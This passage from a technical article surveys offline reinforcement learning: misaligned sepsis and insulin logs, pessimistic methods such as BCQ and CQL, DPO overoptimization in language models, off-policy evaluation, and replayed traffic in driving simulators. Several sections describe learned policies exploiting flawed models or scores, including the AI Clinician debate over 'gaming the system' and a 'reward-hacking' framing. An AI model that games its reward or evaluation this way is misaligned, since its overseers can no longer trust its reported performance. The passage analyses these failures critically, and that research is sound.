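| Correct | 55 | Vasopressor | 75 |

In the faulty data, low blood pressure recovers without treatment and the vasopressor has no effect. Tang and co-workers propose correcting this by shifting the treatments by one time step, so that the reading at the end of one window is paired with the treatment in the next.

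They found the error in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. In their simulations, a policy trained on misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. A policy trained on correctly aligned data reduced mortality by 8–10%. Testing on data that is misaligned in the same way doesn't reveal the error. The policy results come from simulations based on clinical data, so the size of the benefit in a hospital remains unknown.

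A misaligned log, like a replayed record, pairs outcomes with the wrong treatments. But the misaligned log still contains some information about the drug, because a patient on a vasopressor in one window is often still on it in the next. Misalignment is also easier to repair, since the correct treatment is in the neighbouring row.

Lu and colleagues had already dealt with this problem in their 2020 study by moving measurements made after a treatment, but within the same hour, into the next time step. They noted that few reinforcement-learning studies took this precaution.

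The length of the window matters too. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that steps of one or two hours, rather than the conventional four, gave the best overall performance and stability. This fits the simulated diabetes trial by Frost and colleagues, who attribute part of the damage from longer windows to distorted estimates of how soon a treatment takes effect. Small errors in unfamiliar states then add up over an episode.

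### Small samples and high doses

The study by Ji and colleagues shows that logged data does not always lead to undertreatment. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The system sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group. It learns a model of how patients move between groups. The reward is 100 if a patient survives 90 days and −100 if the patient dies.

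Trajectory inspection identifies cases in which the policy recommends unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. A clinician then compares the model's predictions for those patients with their full medical records.

One such patient was recovering well from heart surgery. For patients in her group, clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

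The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom had received the aggressive treatment and survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 13 had died. The model therefore estimated a survival rate of 100% for the aggressive treatment and 92% for the usual one. But if the true rate were 92% for both, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The original system ignored treatments with fewer than five examples in a group, and this one just passed that limit.

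Choosing the treatment with the best of 25 noisy estimates favours treatments that only a few patients received and that happened to be followed by good outcomes. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 patient groups in which clinicians had chosen the policy's preferred treatment least often. On average, each group had 6.4 examples of that treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 groups, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 groups, and a large dose in 49 of those.

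The errors were towards higher doses because clinicians usually gave these patients no vasopressors, so a rare alternative was likely to involve more. For the sickest patients, the usual dose is high, so a rare alternative is likely to be lower. Good outcomes that occurred by chance in small samples could therefore produce both the overtreatment of mild cases and the undertreatment of severe ones that Lu and colleagues found. They too suggest that recommendations outside normal practice are a likely source of problems.

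The model also made stays too short, because the original code treated every patient who reached the data's limit of 20 time steps as if the stay had ended there. The model learned that even a critically ill patient might leave intensive care within hours. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training data. This is a case of model exploitation, because the policy gained from a recovery that the model predicted wrongly.

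### Extrapolation error and pessimism

The data contains no examples of some doses in a given state. Q-learning still has to estimate their values, because the maximum in its training target covers every available dose. A neural network extrapolates these values from patterns it learned elsewhere. If one estimate is too high, the maximum selects it and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the dose.

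Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which first learns which actions are plausible in each state according to the data and then considers only those. A year later, Aviral Kumar and co-workers introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps every action available but lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. It adds a multiple of this penalty to the training error:

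log Σₐ exp Q(o, a) − Q(o, d)

Here d is the logged dose. Suppose the estimated values are −3 for the logged dose and −1 for the only alternative, a dose that nobody gave. The penalty is then 2.13. Lowering the alternative's value to −5 reduces the penalty to 0.13, so training lowers the estimated value of the dose that nobody gave.

Researchers call this approach *pessimism* because the learner assumes that poorly supported actions are worse than estimated. Romero-Hernández and Camara used two simple forms of it in their sedation policies. They took the lower of two networks' value estimates, and they penalised the policy for moving away from the clinicians' doses.

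Pessimism would help with the six lucky patients, but it can't correct confounding. The pooled row of the invented log has 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients, so both estimates are precise. A pessimistic learner that doesn't observe severity would still estimate that treatment increases mortality.

Pessimism can even cause undertreatment. Suppose a learner that does observe severity adds three standard errors to each mortality estimate. For mild patients, only 100 of whom were treated, the estimate rises from 2% to 6.2% with treatment and from 4% to 6.0% without it. The learner therefore withholds a treatment that halves their mortality, because clinicians used it too rarely to allow a precise estimate.

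High doses are especially hard to assess in this way. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) found that sepsis patients who received large volumes of fluid were fewer and more varied than other patients, which made it hard for BCQ to infer the effects of high doses. The study's method treats fluids and vasopressors as separate parts of an action, so it can learn from data on related combinations.

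### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can protect a policy from a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Anqi Li and co-workers trained offline algorithms on standard benchmark data with wrong rewards. Some policies performed well even when all the rewards were set to zero or negated. An agent learning online from the same rewards would normally fail.

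The explanation by Li and co-workers combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic agent expects a low return if it leaves the situations covered by the data, so it has an incentive to stay within them for as long as possible. The paper calls this a survival instinct. If recordings of a hopping robot end whenever the robot falls, the agent stays within the data by continuing to hop, whatever the reward is.

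In a hospital log, this effect could limit the damage from an excessive drug penalty. If clinicians always gave insulin at readings above 300 mg/dL, a pessimistic agent would have no examples of withholding it there and would tend to stay near the clinicians' doses. This protection depends on the log containing few examples of the bad policy. In the invented log, 100 severely ill patients went untreated, so a pessimistic agent could still learn to withhold treatment. The benchmark results therefore don't guarantee that a dosing policy trained on a wrong reward would perform well.

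Pessimism does not provide this protection on a replayed record. The agent learns from its own doses and can try any dose. After enough exploration, its data include zero doses at every kind of reading, so a penalty for rare actions does not apply to them. Zero dosing also never leads to an unfamiliar state, because the next reading comes from the recording and stays within the range that the clinician's insulin maintained. A real patient left without insulin might reach 400 mg/dL, where the log has few examples and a pessimistic learner would predict a low return.

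Adding CQL or BCQ to a replay environment would therefore not restore the missing information. Their pessimism can work as intended only if they learn from the clinician's logged doses.

### Offline training on human preferences

A related problem occurs when developers train language models on a fixed set of answer pairs, each marked with the answer people preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods raise the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, without collecting new answers or training a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and co-workers found that answer quality can rise and then fall as training moves the model further from its starting point, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The preference data cover only a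 small part of what a model can write, so training can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared. In a later paper, *Sail into the Headwind*, Paria Rashidinejad and Yuandong Tian distinguish two errors that arise when the data cover some answers poorly: a bad answer can look better than it is, and a good one can look worse. The first resembles the treatment that looked superior because six patients were lucky, and the second resembles a useful treatment with too few examples to show its benefit. Their method makes training more cautious about poorly covered answers and gradually adjusts the preference labels. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. As in the medical studies, the data contain a real link between answers and judgements, but the link is unreliable where examples are few.

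## How a policy can exploit a score computed from old records

Researchers can't run a new dosing policy on patients who have already left the hospital, so they use *off-policy evaluation* to estimate its return from records that other people's decisions produced. Unlike on a replayed record, the policy can often change the glucose part of its score, because its choices determine how much each past patient counts. It can therefore score well by giving weight to patients who recovered for other reasons, or to very few patients.

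### Reweighting old outcomes

The standard method is *importance sampling*. It weights each recorded patient by the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the clinicians would choose it. If a patient's record contains several decisions, the method multiplies their ratios. The estimate is the average of each patient's return times the patient's weight. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula, which in this notation is

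w = Πₜ π(dₜ | oₜ) / b(dₜ | oₜ)

V = (1/N) · Σ w·G

where dₜ is the logged dose, π the new policy, b the behaviour policy, G a patient's return and N the number of patients.

In the previous section's invented log of 2,000 patients, for example, clinicians treated 10% of the mild patients and 90% of the severe ones. To evaluate a policy that treats no one, the method gives treated patients a weight of zero, untreated mild patients a weight of 1/0.9 and untreated severe patients a weight of 1/0.1. The 36 deaths among the untreated mild patients count as 40, and the 50 among the untreated severe patients count as 500. The estimate is 540 deaths, which is correct.

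If the records don't include severity, the clinicians appear to have treated every patient with a probability of one half. Every untreated patient then has a weight of 2, and the estimate is only 172 deaths, compared with the 358 that occurred under the clinicians. The method therefore needs an accurate estimate of the clinicians' behaviour policy.

*Self-normalised* or *weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

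V = Σ w·G / Σ w

The result is a weighted average of returns that patients actually had. A few heavily weighted patients can still dominate it, so researchers also calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, with severity recorded, the effective sample size is 360 out of 2,000, because 100 untreated severe patients account for half the total weight. If every weight is either zero or the same positive number, the effective sample size is the number of patients with a positive weight.

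### Scoring well by avoiding the data

Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments by tossing a coin, and each of four patients gets a reward of −1. The treatments are equally good, so every policy has a true value of −1. The estimate gives a patient a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, if the policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and a weight of zero otherwise. The table shows the estimates for four policies, before and after adding 2 to every reward.

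| Policy | Average weight | Estimate, all rewards −1 | Estimate, all rewards +1 | Self-normalised estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, as the clinicians did | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Repeat all four logged choices | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Repeat one logged choice | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and 1 |
| Repeat no logged choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

When rewards are negative, the policy that never takes a logged action gets the best score, even though the log contains no information about that policy. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change which treatment is better, but it reverses the ranking of policies by score.

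Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) named this problem *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. In their example, a system has to choose one of k answers to each question. In terms of rewards, the right answer earns 2 and any other earns 1. The logged answers were chosen uniformly at random, so each had a probability of 1/k, and the estimate multiplies an answer's reward by k if the policy repeats it. If every question in the log is different, a policy that memorises all the logged answers gets an estimate of at least k. With 100 possible answers, that is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2 per question. Subtracting 2 from every reward removes the advantage of memorising, but a policy that avoids every logged answer then gets an estimate of zero, the same as a policy that is always right.

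Importance sampling is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance if the logging policy gives every action some chance and the probabilities are correct. This guarantee does not cover a policy that a learning algorithm chooses by searching many policies for the highest estimate. The algorithm can raise the estimate by making the weights large or small instead of finding better actions, and a flexible policy gives it more ways to do this. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that the 2015 paper illustrates propensity overfitting without formally defining it, and proposes a formal measure of the gap between this kind of learning and ordinary supervised learning.

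The importance weights should average 1, so an average far from 1 is a warning sign. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend self-normalisation because it builds this average into the estimate. A self-normalised estimate can't leave the range of the observed rewards, and adding a constant to every reward shifts every policy's estimate by that constant. The estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

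Even with self-normalisation, a policy can get a high score by matching the clinicians' decisions only for patients who survived. Suppose the coin-tossing clinicians see ten patients and eight survive. A policy that agrees with them on five of the survivors and disagrees on everyone else has an average weight of 1 and an estimated survival rate of 100%, with or without self-normalisation. Testing the policy on patients whose records were not used to choose it would reveal this overfitting to chance outcomes, but not confounding, because healthier patients are also more likely to go untreated in the test data.

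The method also needs a log that covers the actions the new policy might take. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a recommender system whose logged actions came from a limited range. Moving the new policy towards or past the edge of that range lowered the average weight and raised the self-normalised estimate. Maximising the estimate therefore favoured policies further from the data, which is the problem self-normalisation was meant to solve.

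Another option is to add a correction to the plain estimate based on how far the average weight is from 1. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for corrections of this kind. In the coin-toss example, the formula β + (1/N) · Σ w·(G − β) with β = −1 gives the correct value of −1 for all four policies, but for the policy that never matches the log, it simply returns the β that the analyst chose.

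### The AI Clinician and the patients who received no drugs

Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs came top in their own rankings of sepsis treatment policies. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, who received fluids, vasopressors, both or neither in each four-hour step. The reward again depended only on survival. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest.

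Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A self-normalised version that calculates weights decision by decision gave more plausible values, but it ranked never treating anyone above the learned policy, the physicians' policy and random treatment. A policy that never treats gives every dose a probability of zero, so a single dose removes the rest of a patient's stay from the estimate. The patients who remained had received neither fluids nor vasopressors and had a lower risk of death from the start.

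The learned policy was also hard to evaluate, because an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues don't report this count for the policy of never treating, so it is unclear how many patients its high score is based on.

Long stays rarely match the new policy, because it has to agree with every recorded decision. If it has an independent 80% chance of agreeing with clinicians at each step, it will match 41% of four-step stays but only 5% of 13-step stays. The average stay in the data was 13 steps, but for patients who matched the learned policy it was 3.7. The estimate therefore depended on a few unusually short stays.

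Another method, which used a model of patients to reduce noise, favoured the learned policy, but estimates from the model alone were far too optimistic. The physicians' policy was worth about 30, and a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died.

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both that paper and, later in 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (the AI Clinician study), whose published code Ji and colleagues rebuilt. The study built 500 models from different groupings of the patients and used weighted importance sampling to choose one. On records from a separate set of hospitals, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The study also compared these policies with random treatment and with giving no drugs.

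Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They considered this a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. They argued that some patients die despite the best possible care, and these deaths count against the clinicians. If a policy recommends something different for such patients, their deaths get almost no weight in its score, so it could "game the system" by disagreeing with clinicians in difficult cases.

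Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, corresponding to about 30% mortality, compared with 40% in the data. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the score for giving no drugs came only from the healthiest patients, so comparing it with the other scores was meaningless. They denied that the same bias explained their own policy's score, arguing that a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. In 513 of the 750 patient groups, clinicians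 had chosen the policy's preferred treatment more than 5% of the time.

They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data, and had left out the patients for whom starting treatment is the difficult decision. They wrote that one unusual patient could not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and stressed that the system was not ready for clinical use.

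The reply shows that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but it doesn't rule out a milder form of the bias. A policy can recommend more drugs on average and still agree with the recorded treatment mainly in short stays or for patients with a better outlook. The records also provide little evidence about a long sequence of treatments if clinicians chose each one only 5% of the time. With a 5% chance of agreement at each of three steps, only about one patient in 8,000 would match at all three.

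The AI Clinician learned by maximising survival in a model of patients. Training did not reward it for disagreeing with clinicians, so it is too strong to accuse it of gaming the system in that sense. The team used importance sampling later, to choose among the 500 resulting models, and this could have favoured a model with a lucky estimate. Testing on a second set of hospitals guards against luck, but not against a bias that affects both datasets.

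The same weakness affects a simpler check, in which researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The AI Clinician study found the lowest mortality where the two doses agreed. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar U-shaped curve for their own policy, but also for random treatment and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients tend to receive more treatment (confounding by indication), so even a policy of never treating appears to do best where clinicians followed it.

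*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the lesson of the sepsis debate as "the standard reward-hacking problem in offline RL" and recommends frequent intermediate rewards. Such rewards would help with long stays, because an early reward depends on fewer matching decisions. But the score can be wrong even when the reward, such as survival, is exactly what the designer wants. The patients whose treatment matched the policy may have been healthier to begin with, and changing the reward would not make them representative.

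### Fitted Q-evaluation and the stroke registry

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the weights by learning the value of a fixed policy from all the logged transitions. It starts with a rough estimate of the value of each action, then repeatedly fits a new estimate to the target

r + γ · Σₐ π(a | o′) · Q(o′, a)

The target in fitted Q-evaluation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the new policy would do next. Unlike the Q-learning target, it contains no maximum that would select overestimated values. Fitted Q-evaluation uses data from every patient, but it has to extrapolate if the new policy chooses actions that are rare in the log.

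Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested the method on a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policies chose among six strategies for preventing further blood clots, first during the acute phase and again at discharge. Importance sampling was not practical because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the data. Across about 450 training runs, Q-learning methods estimated the values of their own policies at 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

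The standard reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, measured on a scale from 0 to 6. Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and compared its estimated value with the physicians'. Adding a penalty for early deterioration made the policy look even better. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from pre-treatment information and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

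| Follow-up | Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three months | Standard plus a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three months | Disability minus its prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Three months | Disability and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One year | Disability | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
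| One year | Disability minus its prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even the gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of a point. With so many patients, a gain this small can still be statistically significant.

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. The outcome depends on both how ill a patient was at the start and how well the treatment worked, and the value estimate can attribute the effect of one to the other. A standard sensitivity check did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result, and by that measure the gain of 0.0101 looked very robust. But severity was recorded, and the check does not test whether the value estimate handled it correctly.

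Subtracting a prediction that uses only pre-treatment information should not change the true difference between two policies, because both would treat the same patients and their values would change by the same amount, just as the recorded glucose readings cancel out on a replayed record. The one-year gain disappeared after the subtraction, which suggests that it came from estimation errors. Rhee's conclusion that there is no clear evidence of improvement holds whether or not it did. The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because the standard reward also included separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which the corrected version left out.

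The prediction may also have absorbed some real treatment benefit. Rhee puts this at 27% at most, which would raise the corrected gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. The policy had little room to improve on the physicians because most patients already received treatment that followed the guidelines. Since 98.3% of the recorded features barely changed between the two decisions, the study provides little evidence about long sequences of treatment.

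Rhee reviewed three highly cited clinical studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation. That leaves their results unconfirmed by this method but doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Estimates compared with true returns

Researchers can check how accurate an estimate is in a simulator but not with hospital data, because nobody knows the true return of a policy that no patient has received. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) generated eight artificial diseases with hidden states, symptoms and 16 possible treatments. For each disease, they simulated a clinical trial with 131,072 episodes of care and trained several offline algorithms on the results. They estimated the value of each policy from another 131,072 episodes, then ran it on 1,000 new simulated patients to measure its true return.

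The table gives each estimator's root-mean-square error across all eight diseases for four of the policies. The first row shows the policies' true returns for one disease, for scale. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged treatments, AWAC stays fairly close to them, and TD3+BC combines imitation with learning from rewards.

| | Behaviour cloning | AWAC | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
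| True return for one disease | 24.4 | 30.1 | 71.3 | 79.4 |
| Error: importance sampling | 2.3 | 4.3 | 81.0 | 37.7 |
| Error: self-normalised | 2.3 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 10.7 |
| Error: decision by decision | 2.3 | 4.4 | 112.8 | 56.0 |
| Error: decision by decision, self-normalised | 6.7 | 8.4 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Error: regression model of returns | 12.3 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 106.4 |

The estimates were reasonably accurate for behaviour cloning and AWAC, the two policies most likely to choose the logged treatment. For the policies that did much better than the simulated trial, the errors were often as large as the gains a researcher would hope to find. Self-normalised importance sampling was the most accurate method for conservative Q-learning, with an error of 10.7, but its error for TD3+BC was 36.2.

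These tests were easier than a real evaluation in some ways. The simulated trial assigned treatments at random, with better treatments more likely, so the sickest patients did not systematically receive different care. It was also far larger than real trials of this type, the largest of which had 2,876 patients. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that the estimators are unlikely to do better in a hospital. But the reported errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so the results are evidence that the scores are unreliable but don't establish that the policies exploited them. The benchmark did not include fitted Q-evaluation.

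In January 2019, Gottesman and co-workers published in *Nature Medicine* a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Hargrave and colleagues cite them for the claim that most medical datasets are too small for off-policy evaluation. The EpiCare results support this claim, since even the much larger simulated datasets did not produce reliable estimates for policies that differed from the logged treatment.

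### A replay method that discards disagreements

Replaying a log can give an unbiased score when the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents a replay method for systems that choose which news article to show a visitor. The log comes from a period when the website chose articles this way. The method goes through the visits in order, and the new system chooses an article for each visitor. If the choice matches the article in the log, the method keeps the visit and records whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, it discards the visit, and the new system learns nothing from it.

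The score is the average number of clicks per remaining visit. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes the same procedure, run until it has a chosen number of matches. Because the logged articles were chosen at random, a match is equally likely for every kind of visitor, so the remaining visits are a fair sample. With 20 articles to choose from, the method keeps about one visit in 20. Li and colleagues compared its scores with live tests on the Yahoo! front page and found the scores accurate.

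Li's method works because it discards events in which the agent's action differs from the recorded one. Replaying a patient record omits this step. If the clinician gave 2 units of insulin and the agent picks 5, the replay environment keeps the event and treats the next reading as the result of 5 units. Open-loop driving scores also keep the moments when the new system's choice differs from the recorded driver's.

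Discarding the events where the policy and the record disagree would not be enough to evaluate insulin doses from hospital records. Clinicians don't choose doses at random. They tend to give healthier patients less insulin, so a policy that gives little insulin would be scored on a healthier group of patients. Insulin also affects a patient's later readings, whereas the article shown to one visitor doesn't determine who visits next. If the method discarded one dose and continued with the same patient, the next reading would still reflect the clinician's insulin. The method would have to keep only patients whose whole sequence of doses matched the policy's, and in long hospital stays very few would.

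## When only part of the world is replayed: driving, trading and software agents

The news-article method in the previous section discards about 19 visits in 20, because the log shows only how each visitor responded to the article they saw. A shop that tests a new ordering rule on last year's demand can use every day of the record. Customers would have wanted the same goods whatever the shop had ordered, so it can calculate the sales, leftover stock and profit under the new rule. Replay works here because the agent doesn't affect the recorded part of the world, and its effect on the rest is known. In traffic, large trades and software, at least one of these conditions fails.

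### Recorded demand

For the shop, demand is the exogenous part of the state. To score a new policy, a researcher also needs the stock and the reward. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both follow from known rules, so only the distribution of the exogenous part is unknown. The researcher can then calculate the return of any policy on a recorded sequence. The agent doesn't have to explore, and the researcher doesn't need the importance weights used in off-policy evaluation. Researchers can train a policy on some sequences and test it on others, as in ordinary supervised learning.

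In their example, a sailor must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. There is a 49% chance of an east wind, in which the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind, the routes take 50 and 51. The averages are 74.5 and 26.5, so the second route is better. A record of past winds shows how long both routes would have taken each day, because the sailor's choice doesn't change the wind.

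An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on such records, but it has to learn by trial and error that its actions never affect demand. Sinclair and colleagues avoid this with a planner that computes the best decisions in hindsight from a whole recorded sequence. The policy then learns from the planner's values. They tested the method on assigning virtual machines to servers, using real request histories from a large cloud provider. It was the only approach that consistently beat the rules already in use, by 0.1% to 5%.

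Hindsight can mislead because the planner has information that the agent won't have. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 6 points or bet on a coin toss that gives 10 points for a correct guess. The planner has the result of the toss, so it values the bet at 10 and chooses it, but the bet is worth only 5 on average to an agent that has to guess. Sinclair and colleagues call this error hindsight bias and find that it is small in many resource-management problems.

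The agent must still observe demand, even though it can't influence it. The theorem by Dietterich and colleagues allows a designer to remove the exogenous part of the *reward*, such as income that arrives whatever the shop orders. A policy that ignored demand altogether would order badly. Removing exogenous reward doesn't always make learning easier, either. It lowers their bound on the number of trials needed only if

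Var(exogenous return) > −2 · Cov(exogenous return, remaining return)

If the exogenous part of the return has a variance of 4, the rest has a variance of 9, and their covariance is −3, the total return has a variance of 7. Removing the exogenous part raises this to 9, because the two parts partly cancelled each other out.

Dietterich and colleagues also developed algorithms that search data for exogenous variables, which are parts of the state whose next value can be predicted from their current value almost as well without knowing the action or the rest of the state. The algorithms need transitions in which the agent's actions took effect. In a fully replayed patient record, the agent's actions don't change glucose, so the algorithms would classify it as exogenous.

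*Deep Inventory Management* (2022) shows that replay can work well when the conditions roughly hold. The study turned historical data into a simulator and used it to train an ordering agent with DirectBackprop. According to *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), the simulator is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the result. It also represents random delivery times, correlated demand and sales lost when stock runs out. Training can start from any stock level, including levels the shop never had, because the recorded demand is equally valid for all of them.

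The team then tested the agent for 26 weeks on 10,000 products, randomly assigning each to the agent or to the existing system of one of the world's largest supply chains. The agent cut inventory by about 12%, with no statistically significant change in revenue. This is stronger evidence than any score on the recordings, because real customers could respond to empty shelves during the trial. The trial could still have missed a small loss of revenue.

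### When the record contains sales instead of demand

A shop's records often show what customers bought, which is less than they wanted if the shop ran out. In an invented example, customers want 4, 10, 6 and 12 units of a perishable product in four successive weeks. The shop stocks 6 units each week, so it records sales of 4, 6, 6 and 6. Each unit costs $3 and sells for $10, and leftovers are worthless.

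| Weekly stock | Profit calculated from true demand | Profit calculated from recorded sales |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $112 | $112 |
| 6 | $148 | $148 |
| 10 | $180 | $100 |
| 12 | $176 | $76 |

The best choice in the table is 10 units if sales are calculated from true demand, but 6, the amount the shop already stocked, if they are taken from the record. In the recorded data a seventh unit never sells, so it only adds cost. Above the old stock level, the shop therefore has the same problem as the dosing agent, because more of the action brings a penalty and no possible benefit. Below that level, the recorded data gives the right answer.

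Demand may also depend on earlier decisions, since customers who find an empty shelf may go elsewhere the following week. Very large orders may lengthen a supplier's delivery times. Sinclair and colleagues describe resource requests as independent of the agent's decisions only "to a first-order approximation". A trial with real customers can show how far a new policy can depart from the old one before this approximation fails.

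### Other cars that follow their logs

Driving simulators commonly replay recorded traffic around a car that the agent controls. The agent's steering and acceleration move its own car according to the laws of motion, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Real drivers are not exogenous, because they would respond to the agent.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities with a simulator built around it. In its *open-loop* mode, every car, including the agent's, follows the recording, and the score measures how close the agent's planned path is to the human driver's. In its *closed-loop* mode, the agent's car carries out the agent's plan, while the other cars either follow their logs, which makes the traffic *non-reactive*, or respond according to a rule.

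Replayed traffic can hide a serious flaw in a reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained cars on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. With their default settings, the reward at each step was

r = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. The car loses reward for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, gains none for making progress, and can never earn more than zero.

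Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that the best policy under this reward, in responsive traffic, is to stand still. Suppose the agent stops in its lane with another car 30 metres behind, travelling at 10 metres per second. A real driver would brake and stop at a safe distance, so the agent would keep a perfect score of zero. In replayed traffic, the other car continues along its recorded path and hits the agent's car three seconds later. The distance d falls to zero, and the reward falls to −1.

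The agent therefore has to keep moving to avoid cars that can't brake. The collision penalty accidentally rewards progress, but only where a recorded car would hit the agent if it stopped. On an empty road, standing still remains optimal. In the insulin example, wrong dynamics made a reasonable reward produce a harmful policy, whereas here they partly compensate for a bad reward. The flaw in the reward could show up once other drivers respond to the agent.

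In their main method, Lu and colleagues combined this reward with training the car to imitate human drivers. They chose the simple reward because imitation would supply normal driving behaviour. The table shows the results for policies trained on the full dataset. A failure means that the car collided or left the road, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
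|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 6.7% | 77.8% |
| Both | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95.3% |

The policy trained only by reinforcement learning covered more than three-quarters of the human distance without any reward for doing so. This is consistent with Jaeger and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because Lu and colleagues didn't train the same policy in responsive traffic. In one of their examples, this policy slows down in an intersection and a car hits it from behind. They also found that a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover considerably more distance with little loss of safety.

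Some collisions in replayed traffic are artefacts of the replay. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of their combined method and 40 of an imitation method. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitation method's, another vehicle ran into the agent's car because that car was no longer where the human driver had been. A responsive driver might have avoided many of these collisions.

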